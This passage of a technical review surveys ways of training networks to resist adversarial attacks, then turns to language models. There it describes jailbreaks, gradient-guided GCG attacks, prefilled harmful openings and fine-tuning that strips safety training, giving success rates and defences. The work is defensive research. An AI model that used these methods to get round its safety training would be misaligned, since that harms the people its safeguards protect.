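| WideResNet-34-20 | 193 million | 41.12% | 42.59% | 46.58% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 30.97% | 12.12% | 30.36% |
| ViT-L | 303 million | 34.26% | 12.85% | 31.79% |

Muon did best on the two large convolutional networks, while SGD did best on the smallest one and on both vision transformers. In a smaller ImageNet test with training on both l-infinity and l1 attacks, SGD reached 22.22% l-infinity robust accuracy, compared with 19.04% for Muon and 7.62% for AdamW.

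These differences may reflect tuning as much as implicit bias. AdamW's clean accuracy on the vision transformers was only 17% to 18%, so training had largely failed. The default attack, a self-adjusting version of PGD with ten steps, is weaker than the full AutoAttack, yet every figure in the table is well below the 53.42% accuracy that Rice, Wong and Kolter's 2020 network keeps under AutoAttack. An improvement of two or three points over a weak baseline might disappear with a better training recipe.

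Yan and colleagues also prove that Muon limits each layer's spectral norm, which could help because the product of these norms limits how steep the network can be. With exact updates and a small enough starting norm, the limit is one divided by the weight decay, or 2,000 per layer at their setting of 0.0005. Two such layers could amplify a change by a factor of four million, so the limit is too loose to explain why the networks trained with Muon were more robust. Yan and colleagues describe it as a structural property, not a tight guarantee of robustness.

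### Starting weights and training time

The two-pixel functions show how starting weights can make a network fragile. Pixels a and b are equal in every training image, so each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both weights. With a squared-error loss and weights that start at zero, training ends at ½a + ½b. If the weights start at 9.5 and −9.5, training adds 0.5 to each and ends at 10a − 9b, which is 19 times as sensitive to an l-infinity attack. Nothing in the training data would correct the difference between the weights.

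With cross-entropy, the weights keep growing after the classifier fits the data, but only logarithmically, so the influence of the starting weights fades slowly. Weight decay would shrink the unwanted difference faster.

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, tested starting weights mainly on graph networks, which classify linked items, such as scientific papers linked by citations. An attacker can add or remove links. On two collections of papers, networks that started with more widely spread random weights were easier to attack. When the attacker could change 30% or 40% of the links, the attacks' success rate varied by 5 to 15 percentage points depending on the spread.

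With longer training, clean accuracy rose and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack rose to a peak and then fell. Stopping near that peak would have kept most of the clean accuracy.

Ennadir and colleagues explain both effects with an upper limit on how much an attack can change the network's output. For a network with T layers after t epochs, the limit is

ε × the product over all layers of (2ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W\*‖)

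where W₀ is a layer's starting weight matrix and W\* is the matrix that training approaches. For graph networks, the limit also depends on how the items are linked. The formula grows with the starting weights and the number of epochs, but it is far too loose to predict the measured effects. After 100 epochs, the factor 2ᵗ alone is about 10³⁰ for every layer. A sharper version replaces 2 with a number close to 1 when the learning rate is small, but an upper limit can still rise while the network's actual vulnerability falls.

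The largest effect was on an ordinary network trained on MNIST. At an attack budget of 0.1, robust accuracy differed by about 60 percentage points between the best and worst of four common ways of setting the starting weights, although clean accuracy was similar. This is a good reason to compare starting methods before blaming the architecture or the data. But the attack was PGD, which can overstate robustness, and the main experiments did not compare against adversarial training, so they do not show that good starting weights could replace it.

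### Penalising the input gradient

An engineer can also add a term to the loss that favours smoother functions. Adding the first-order damage of an l-infinity attack to the ordinary loss gives

L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

where ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁ is the l1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input x. This is an input-gradient penalty, and it approximates the worst-case loss in adversarial training. At each step, the training algorithm computes the gradient for the clean image, adds its absolute values to the loss, and then differentiates the total with respect to the weights. It needs no search for an attacked image.

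Like adversarial training, the penalty can distinguish the two-pixel functions. For an image with a score of 1 and ε = 0.03, the penalised loss is 0.32 for ½a + ½b and 0.47 for 10a − 9b. These values are close to the exact losses under attack, 0.32 and 0.50.

For a linear classifier, a penalty on the gradient of the score is a penalty on the size of the weights. Li and colleagues prove that, for separable data, adversarial training with a perturbation budget too large for any linear classifier to withstand is equivalent to clean training with this penalty. Faghri and colleagues show that an extremely small penalty is enough to find the most robust linear classifier. But when they weakened the robustness term in TRADES on CIFAR-10, robustness fell.

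One problem with the penalty is that a network can reduce it by becoming more confident. Multiply the weights of 10a − 9b by ten, so that the score rises from 1 to 10. The decision boundary stays where it was, but the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes tiny. With ε = 0.1, the penalised loss is 0.0009, while the true loss under attack is 9.0. Yan and colleagues give a condition that avoids this problem. To first order, a network withstands an l-infinity attack if

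m(x) > ε‖∇ₓm(x)‖₁

where m is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both sides by ten, so greater confidence alone does not help.

Curvature is another problem, as it is for one-step adversarial training. The slope of a ReLU network changes abruptly at each crease, so the gradient can be small at the image but large on the other side of a nearby crease.

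Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) report much better results with smooth activation functions in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained vision transformers on clean ImageNet photographs with a gradient penalty. In their main comparison, the best of these models reached about 52% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, using about 60% of the computation of adversarial training, which reached 56%. This is the strongest evidence here that a network can become robust without training on attacked images. However, the method approximates adversarial training much more closely than a change of optimiser does, because its penalty is based on the damage an attack would do.

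### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights themselves change slightly. Its objective is

minimise over θ: max over v of L(θ + v), with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ

where v is a change to the weights and ρ is its largest allowed length. One step of SAM works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
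2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

The method resembles adversarial training, but it attacks the weights instead of the image. In a fully connected first layer with weight matrix W, changing the input from x to x + δ has the same effect on the layer's output as adding a matrix of length ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖ to W. A network that is robust to weight changes of length up to ρ is therefore also robust to any input change for which ‖Wδ‖ is at most ρ‖x‖.

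If W is large, however, this covers only very small input changes. For the earlier two-pixel functions, with a = b = 1 and ρ = 0.05, a weight change can lower either score by at most 0.07, so SAM assigns both functions the same loss. To lower the score by the same amount, an input attack must change each pixel by 0.07 for ½a + ½b, but by only 0.004 for 10a − 9b. SAM therefore does not favour the robust function over the fragile one in this case. Any benefit in a deep network must come from the way SAM changes several layers together.

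Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) seems to improve robustness somewhat. In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found that using SAM on clean images made networks more robust than ordinary training, without lowering clean accuracy. They suggest SAM as an alternative to adversarial training when clean accuracy is the priority, but not as a way to match the robustness adversarial training gives.

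Yan and colleagues combined SAM with adversarial training, using ρ = 0.05 and the same attacks as in their tests of Muon:

| Network and optimiser | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, SGD | 80.02% | 44.11% | 37.23% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Muon | 83.16% | 46.71% | 43.81% |
| WideResNet-34-10, SAM | 80.53% | 46.08% | 46.20% |
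| ViT-B, SGD | 64.65% | 30.97% | 26.15% |
| ViT-B, Muon | 60.66% | 30.36% | 19.93% |
| ViT-B, SAM | 51.70% | 28.08% | 28.52% |

SAM's main advantage was at the end of training. Its robust accuracy did not decline on either network, while SGD's fell by about seven points on the convolutional network and five on the vision transformer. An engineer who saves the best checkpoint would gain much less from SAM, and on the vision transformer would do better with SGD. SAM also needs a second gradient for every weight update, but the attack takes up most of the computation in adversarial training. In one comparison with l2 attacks, SAM took 12% longer than Muon.

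## Changing the data, the labels and the timing of training

Optimisers and penalties affect what a network learns from a fixed set of labelled images. Engineers can also change the images, the labels, or when the network sees them during training. A class label describes an image's thousands of brightness values with only one word, and more detailed labels should leave fewer patterns in the images that fit the labels.

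### Labels for the parts of an object

In theory, giving each cluster its own label stops gradient descent from averaging features. The nearest equivalent for photographs may be to mark where an object's parts are. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, built a network with two stages. A segmenter assigns every pixel to a part of an object or to the background. A tiny classifier then names the object from this map alone, without access to the photograph. Training minimises

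(1 − c) · (loss on the object's class) + c · (loss on the map of parts)

where c is between 0 and 1. A faint texture may be enough to predict "dog", but probably not enough to tell the pixels of the head from those of a foot.

All the networks in their main comparison had adversarial training. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Dataset and training method | Ordinary network, clean | Ordinary network, robust | Part-based network, clean | Part-based network, robust |
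|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-ImageNet, PGD | 74.7% | 37.7% | 86.5% | 39.2% |
| Cityscapes, PGD | 79.5% | 68.4% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| PASCAL-Part, PGD | 47.1% | 37.8% | 52.2% | 38.5% |
| Part-ImageNet, TRADES | 90.6% | 7.7% | 90.8% | 24.1% |
| Cityscapes, TRADES | 96.7% | 52.5% | 97.1% | 63.0% |
| PASCAL-Part, TRADES | 80.2% | 12.6% | 88.5% | 29.5% |

With PGD training, Sitawarin and colleagues picked part-based networks about as robust as the ordinary ones, so the benefit is higher clean accuracy. With TRADES, they aimed for similar clean accuracy, so the benefit is mostly greater robustness. Robust accuracy improved most where the ordinary network had lost nearly all its robustness in exchange for accuracy.

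The two kinds of network are almost the same size, but they differ in architecture as well as labels, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The tasks are also easy. Cityscapes, for instance, only requires telling people from vehicles. When an attack succeeded, it usually left the predicted outlines of the parts correct and changed only their classes. The network had apparently learned to outline the parts in a way that is hard to attack, but it still classified them by patterns that an attacker could reverse.

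*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scaled up the approach, and an expanded version of the paper (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours marking parts in 100 photographs of each of 910 classes, and an older dataset supplied the other 90 classes. More than a million training photographs still had no part labels, so the researchers trained a segmenter on the marked images and used its predictions for the rest. A filter removed impossible predictions, such as a bird's head on a cat.

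Their classifier is an ordinary ResNet-50 with small side layers attached during training. These layers have to predict maps of the parts at three resolutions, 7 × 7, 14 × 14 and 28 × 28, which gives each image 1,029 labelled cells in addition to its class. The side layers are absent when the finished network classifies images, so it costs no more to run. Li and colleagues trained it on two-step PGD attacks at 4/255 and tested it with AutoAttack:

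| Part labels used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Hand-drawn only | 65.5% | 33.0% | 9.4% |
| Hand-drawn and predicted | 67.8% | 38.8% | 13.1% |
| Hand-drawn and predicted, filtered | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |

The gain at 4/255 was one percentage point. Against l2 attacks, which were not used in training, accuracy rose from 21.6% to 24.3%. But averaged over four kinds of attack, Li and colleagues' better training recipe put their baseline 2.2 points above the best earlier ResNet-50, and the part labels added only 1.5 more.

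Hand-drawn labels alone made the network less robust, possibly because it overfitted the small share of images that had them. The design of the side layers also mattered, since three variants with the same labels but different side layers scored between 36.9% and 37.1% at 4/255, below the network with no part labels. Finer labels therefore don't reliably improve robustness, and these experiments leave open whether they would help much without adversarial training, as the theory of feature averaging predicts.

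Li and colleagues also measured how often networks and people make mistakes on the same distorted images, beyond what chance would produce. Adversarial training accounted for most of the increase in this score. Alone, it raised the score from 0.195 to 0.252, while part labels alone raised it to 0.204 and the two together raised it to 0.261.

### From blurred images to sharp ones

A curriculum keeps the labels and changes the order in which the network sees images. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) imitates the development of infant sight by starting training with images that are blurred, low in contrast and weak in colour, then making them clearer as training goes on. The paper reports that the resulting networks rely more on shape and better resist image corruption and adversarial attacks.

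Blur could plausibly have this effect. If an attacker raises one pixel by 0.03 and lowers its neighbour by 0.03, averaging the two pixels cancels the change. A network trained only on blurred images can't use such fine differences, so it has to learn coarser features. But the fine differences return when training switches to sharp images, and they still predict the label. Tsilivis and Kempe found that even without a curriculum, very wide networks learn mostly robust features first and then add fragile ones.

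Measuring robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual perturbation budgets would make a curriculum comparable with other methods. Comparing the curriculum with training on the same images in random order would also be useful, since blurred images might help regardless of when they appear.

The images a network sees early in training can have lasting effects. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2018) trained networks on blurred images and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never became as accurate as those trained only on sharp images, even with further training. Turning the early images upside down did no lasting harm. The researchers compared the effect of blur to critical periods in animals, whose sight may never develop properly if something obstructs it early in life.

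They also tracked the Fisher information of the weights, which measures how strongly a network's outputs respond to small changes in those weights. It rose quickly at first and then fell, which they interpret as the network losing its ability to reorganise. The harm from early blur depended on how long the blur lasted, so the finding does not necessarily conflict with an infant-like curriculum, which begins with blur and removes it gradually. The main result is that poor early data can permanently reduce clean accuracy. It does not show that well-chosen early data can protect a network from later attacks.

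### Starting adversarial training late

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, found that a network trained only on clean images at first can catch up with one trained on adversarial examples from the beginning, and sometimes do better. This suggests that robustness does not have a critical period of its own early in training.

In one experiment, researchers adversarially trained a large CIFAR-10 network for 155 epochs and saved checkpoints along the way. They then used the checkpoints to create adversarial versions of test images and tested the final network on them. The final network was almost as accurate on attacks made with checkpoints from the first epochs as on clean images. The attacks became much more effective starting with checkpoints from the first cut in the learning rate, after epoch 100, when the weights began to settle.

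This alone doesn't prove that the early attacks were useless for training. The final network might resist them precisely because it had trained on attacks like them. Gupta and colleagues therefore left the early attacks out:

1. Train on clean images and record the average loss of each epoch.
2. When an epoch's loss is within a set percentage of the average over the preceding few epochs, treat the network as having levelled off.
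3. From then on, attack every batch with ten steps of PGD, as in ordinary adversarial training.

These results are for runs that stopped early, once the test loss had levelled off after the first cut in the learning rate:

| Network | Attacks begin | Training time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | At the start | 10.9 hours | 87.1% | 49.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Late | 4.1 hours | 87.9% | 53.6% |
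| ResNet-50 | At the start | 5.0 hours | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Late | 1.8 hours | 72.2% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-18 | At the start | 1.9 hours | 71.0% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Late | 0.9 hours | 69.9% | 41.1% |

The attacks in this test took ten steps at 8/255. With 100 steps, the large network still led by 51.2% to 47.4%, so its advantage doesn't depend on the attack being very short. AutoAttack would be a stricter test. The method mainly saves time, and its effect on robustness ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 4.4.

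The delay can be long. Without early stopping, training the large network for all 155 epochs took 2.2 hours on clean images, 14.7 hours with attacks throughout and 7.8 hours with a late start, which implies a switch at around epoch 85. But switching after the learning rate had dropped reduced both clean and robust accuracy. Gupta and colleagues think the smaller steps prevent the network from adapting to the attacks. If so, how late the switch can happen depends more on the training schedule than on anything the network learned in its first epochs.

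### Freezing or rewinding the first layers

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues for protecting the robustness a network has early in training. It studies natural corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, and none of its eight benchmarks includes an adversarial attack.

Yang and colleagues compared the features that a network computes from a clean image with those it computes from a corrupted version. In the shallow layers, which are nearest the input, the features were most alike early in training and became less similar later. This similarity did not decline in the deeper layers. Yang and colleagues then tried two ways of keeping the shallow layers in their early state.

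Early-phase stabilisation is the simpler one. It trains the whole network for a few epochs, freezes the shallow layers and continues to train the rest. Asymmetric weight reversion works like this:

1. Save a copy of the shallow layers' weights early in training.
2. Train the whole network normally until a chosen later epoch.
3. Put the saved weights back into the shallow layers and leave the deeper layers as they are.
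4. Continue training, with a much lower learning rate for the shallow layers.

Their main test used ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with simulated natural corruptions. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of these images correctly. Freezing raised this to 42.5% and rewinding to 43.1%, while SAM reached only 39.8%. Rewinding with a stronger training recipe reached 46.5%, but some of that gain must come from the recipe. When Yang and colleagues combined the methods with other common training techniques, accuracy on clean photographs usually fell by about two points.

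One of their own checks casts doubt on the explanation. On a smaller network, they froze the shallow layers at different epochs, from 0 to 40. Freezing beat ordinary training at every epoch tested, and earlier freezes worked slightly better. In their algorithm, a freeze at epoch 0 leaves the shallow layers at their random starting weights, so those layers can't have learned robust features first. A simpler explanation is that ordinary training teaches the shallow layers to pick up fine detail that corruption destroys, and freezing prevents this.

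Freezing or rewinding a network's shallow layers might reduce adversarial vulnerability too, since fragile features are often fine detail. But image corruptions aren't chosen to exploit a network's weaknesses, so a network can gain a few points on ImageNet-C and still have no robust accuracy against adversarial attacks. Researchers could test the idea by using either method during both ordinary and adversarial training, then running AutoAttack.

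### Calculating which data to change

All these methods start with a guess about which data or which moments in training matter. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) try to calculate this instead. They choose a change they want inside the network and work backwards to the change in the training data that should produce it.

Their theory considers a whole range of possible weight settings, with higher probability for those that give a lower loss. An observable φ is any number that depends on the weights. One example is how much the loss rises when the weights of a single component vary and the others stay fixed. Write ⟨φ⟩ for its average over the possible settings, and h for the amount of some kind of example added to the data. The susceptibility is

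χ = (1/nβ) · ∂⟨φ⟩/∂h, evaluated at h = 0

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how tightly the probability concentrates on low-loss settings. It measures how fast the observable responds when the mix of data begins to shift.

Researchers don't have to retrain the network to estimate this. For a single example with input x and correct output y, the susceptibility is

χ(x, y) = −Cov[ φ, ℓ(x, y) − L ]

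Here ℓ(x, y) is the loss on that example, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance over many weight settings sampled near the trained network. If φ tends to be high in settings where the loss on this example is low, giving the example more weight in the loss favours those settings and raises the average of φ.

With several observables and several kinds of data, the susceptibilities form a matrix, and for small changes

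dμ = χ dh

where dμ lists the changes in the observables and dh the changes in the data. Patterning inverts this relation:

dh = χ⁺ dμ(target)

χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the target, or comes closest to it. Suppose adding one unit of type A examples raises the first observable by 2 and the second by 1, and adding one unit of type B examples raises both by 1. To raise the first by 0.1 without changing the second, the solution is to add 0.1 units of type A and remove 0.1 units of type B.

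Some targets are hard or impossible to reach. If the data barely affect an internal property, the formula gives a change in the data so large that the linear approximation becomes unreliable. If the susceptibility is exactly zero, no change in the available data will reach the target.

Wang and Murfet first tested this on a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. Such models develop an induction circuit, which continues repeated text, for example by predicting "cat" after "the cat … the". The researchers used the susceptibilities to find the pieces of text most closely tied to this circuit, then multiplied the loss on those pieces by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models with each weight. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while weights of 2 and 4 made it form sooner and more strongly. Models with the ordinary weight of 1 typically had one induction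 head, the component that does the copying, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

The result confirms the direction of the prediction, but it isn't very surprising. The selected text was mostly repeated phrases, and anyone who knew what the circuit does could have guessed that removing them would stop it from forming.

### Choosing between rules that fit the same data

The other main experiment is closer to the problem of adversarial examples, because two different rules fit all the training data. Small transformers learned to judge whether sequences of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not correctly nested. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing it on the omitted sequences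 shows which rule it learned.

To influence the choice, Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely a network must set its weights to implement a solution. A lower λ means that more weight settings will do. If solutions A and B have the same loss, the odds in favour of A are roughly

n^(λ_B − λ_A)

With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5 in λ, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of A. New examples can change these odds by raising or lowering λ for one rule, even if both rules classify the new examples correctly.

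Using susceptibilities measured in 30 trained models, Wang and Murfet made two new datasets. One added sequences that would be nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. The other added certain sequences whose counts were almost equal. Both rules reject all of these. They then trained 100 models on each dataset:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
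| Original | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
| With "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% |

The "almost nested" sequences made the nesting rule more demanding, and all 100 models learned to count instead. The "almost equal" sequences shifted models towards the nesting rule, as intended, but not for the predicted reason. They were supposed to raise λ for counting, but λ fell for both rules, and further for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes were too large for a linear approximation. The method was far better at producing the unintended rule than the intended one.

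The theory assumes that gradient descent tends to find the solutions this probability distribution favours, which has some support but no general proof. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that the distribution can even favour a simple solution that fits the data slightly worse. To a first approximation, it prefers the solution with the lower value of

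n · loss + λ · log n

If the simpler solution's loss is 0.001 higher and its λ is 10 lower, it remains favored until there are about 117,000 examples. A fragile rule could therefore persist even when a large dataset contains some evidence against it, if it is much simpler than the robust rule.

### What patterning would need for adversarial examples

Nobody seems to have applied patterning to adversarial vulnerability yet. The observable would have to measure vulnerability itself, for example

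φ(w) = the average over images of [ loss under attack − loss on the clean image ]

A researcher would sample many weight settings near a trained network, attack a set of images at each one, and calculate how φ varies with the loss on each training image. The researcher would then use the formula to decide how much to weight each training image, retrain a network with those weights, and test it with AutoAttack. An observable based on the distance to the decision boundary might be safer, since larger scores can change the loss without moving the boundary.

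The calculation would take a lot of compute. With 1,000 sampled settings, finding the losses on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 50 million evaluations, or 1,000 passes through the data, not counting any attacks. Wang and Murfet list the compute needed to estimate susceptibilities among their method's limitations, along with the small size of their models.

Reweighting may also be too weak to remove the fragility. In the two-pixel example, the loss on every training image depends only on the sum of the two weights, but the fragility comes from the difference between them. If both weights have the same normal prior, the susceptibility of that difference is zero, and no reweighting can reduce the difference. The network needs new images in which the two pixels differ, which adversarial training supplies.

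Real photographs vary in their effect on robustness. In the experiment by Lee, Lee and colleagues, leaving out the hardest photographs made an adversarially trained network slightly more robust. Patterning might select photographs better than a simple ranking by difficulty does, and it could also help choose among synthetic images. A sensible first test would compare patterning with random reweighting and with removal of the hardest images, using a small adversarially trained network whose robust accuracy is high enough to rise or fall.

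## Vulnerability in the training of language models

A language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It generates a reply one token at a time, adding each to the text before predicting the next. Like an image classifier, it can learn a function that differs from the intended one on inputs unlike its training examples.

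### What carries over from images

Text is made of discrete tokens, and replacing one may reverse the meaning of a sentence or leave it intact, so text has no natural perturbation budget. Attackers rarely need to keep their changes small, because they write the whole prompt and it doesn't have to look normal. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent.

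Attackers can still use gradients. The model turns each token into an embedding before its first layer, and the gradient with respect to the embeddings helps them guess which tokens to replace. GCG, a common test attack, uses these gradients to guide a search over tokens. Models that accept images are also vulnerable to ordinary pixel attacks.

The idea of a correct label applies less well to language models. The intended function is a norm of conduct, such as helping with chemistry homework but not with chemical weapons, and no list of correct replies exists. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply, and often let another language model judge the replies. But Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, estimate that in some cases most of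 the replies their judge counted as successful attacks may be false positives. A model could reach a rate of zero by refusing every request, so a useful test also measures how often it answers harmless ones.

### Gaps between the stages of training

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skills. In post-training, developers fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They do this by continuing to train it on a much smaller set of examples, which includes sample replies and people's judgements of which of two replies is better.

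The safety examples cover a much narrower range of inputs than the pre-training text. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the result mismatched generalisation. For example, a model may be able to answer questions in a rare language even though its safety training included almost no requests in that language. The rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English" then fit the safety data equally well, just as ½a + ½b and 10a − 9b fit the same images.

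Safety training also tends to change only the start of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the safety-trained and base versions of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They measured how much the two versions' predictions differed (their KL divergence) at each token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

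The base models, which had no safety training, rarely gave harmful replies when they had to start with the first words of a refusal. Base Llama normally gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had already learned from pre-training text how a refusal continues, so safety training could succeed on its own examples just by making the models more likely to begin one.

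The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the first token of a harmful reply has a probability of 0.5, and the rest has a probability of 0.2 given that token. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.1. If safety training lowers only the first token's probability, to 0.001, the whole reply's probability falls to 0.0002. But if something makes the reply start with that token, the rest still has a probability of 0.2.

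Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training leaves this gap. People who write sample replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on replies that the model writes itself. Once nearly all of those replies open with a refusal, harmful continuations almost never occur, so training has almost none to penalise. When the researchers started the safety-trained Llama's replies with five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

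### Training a model to recover

Their remedy is to train on replies that start badly:

1. Take a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r.
2. Half the time, train the model to refuse at once. Otherwise, pick a number k between 1 and 100, start the reply with the first k tokens of h, and train the model to continue with r.
3. Mix in harmless requests x′ with the model's own earlier answers y′, so that it stays helpful.

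The loss is

0.2 × [ −log p(r | x, first k tokens of h) ] + 0.8 × [ −log p(y′ | x′) ]

where p is the probability that the model gives to a reply, and k is 0 when the refusal comes at once. With only 256 harmful examples, the attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat changed as follows:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
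| GCG, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings, same set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining. But GCG still succeeded on almost a fifth of the requests, and the largest gains were against harmful openings, which are exactly what the new examples train the model to handle. GCG also optimises only for an agreeable opening, so an attack designed for the retrained model might do better, as adaptive attacks on image defences did.

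*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) extends the effect further into the reply by giving the model its safety examples in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on average across three models. The models also became better at resisting the continuation of replies that began with harmful text.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's activations distinguish harmful text more and more clearly as a reply goes on. However, this signal is easy to read only at the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which the researchers insert again partway through the reply. A model can therefore continue a harmful reply even while its activations show that the content is harmful.

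### Fine-tuning after safety training

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, and this can undo its safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and to 87.9% after six. The loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens of the reply, so fine-tuning most quickly changed the part that safety depended on.

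To slow this down, they multiply each token's gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + exp(−β(log p_old − log p_new)))

where p_old is the probability the safety-trained model gave the token and p_new is its current probability. A larger β holds the token closer to its old probability. If fine-tuning has already multiplied a token's probability by 2.7, then w is 0.24 with β = 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, but 0.95 with β = 0.1, the setting for later ones.

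After full training on the harmful examples, the attack success rate was 88.9% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the constrained loss. Fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of summaries also raised the rate, to 23.4% with the ordinary loss, compared with 3.2% under the constrained loss. The constrained loss barely reduced the quality of the summaries, but it lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 41.7% to 37.4%. The method suits a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and keeps the weights private, since anyone who has the weights can use the ordinary loss.

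Which features of a dataset do the damage? Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six datasets and ran three jailbreak attacks on each result:

| Fine-tuning data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.8% |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% |
| General instructions | 20.4% |
| Law | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| Harmful requests and answers, first set | 42.5% |
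| Harmful requests and answers, second set | 61.7% |

Scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the damage. Attacks succeeded more often after training on longer answers or more toxic text (with correlations of about 0.7), and less often when the answers had a more varied vocabulary.

The evidence for these features is thin. The reported p-values, below 0.002 for length and toxicity, are consistent with a sample of 18 (six datasets times three attacks). But results from three attacks on the same model are not independent, and with a sample of six, a correlation of 0.71 gives a p-value of about 0.11. The two harmful datasets also had the longest answers, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of harmful content. The rise of 2.9 points for law and cybersecurity is also small. The underlying figures move in steps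 of 1.25 points, which suggests about 80 test prompts. Even the largest rise for these two datasets, five points under GCG, would then be only four prompts.

### Steering what fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning can also teach a model behavior that its developers did not intend. Models trained on insecure code sometimes start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Several methods are meant to teach the model the task without the unwanted trait.

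*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced preventative steering, which adds a multiple of a persona vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. A persona vector v is the average activation when a model shows a trait, such as flattery, minus the average when it doesn't. Steering changes the activations h to h + αv. Suppose fitting the training examples requires 3 units of flattery and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the 3 units. If the vector supplies them instead, fine-tuning doesn't need to change the weights in that direction, and the level returns to 0 when the vector is removed.

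Inoculation prompting (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) does something similar by adding an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted trait. The instruction is absent when people use the model. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) instead remove the trait's direction from the model's activations during training. They replace each activation vector h with h − (h·v)v, where v is the trait's direction scaled to length 1, so the model can't lower its loss by using that direction. In their tests on emergent misalignment, this cut misaligned answers about tenfold.

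All three papers mainly measure average behaviour. They score replies to prepared questions and don't search for the prompt most likely to bring the trait back. This is a concern for inoculation prompting because it trains the model to show the trait on request, and an attacker can make such a request. Until someone runs this search on models trained in these ways, the results are evidence that these methods reduce accidental harm from fine-tuning, but provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

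### Attacking the activations

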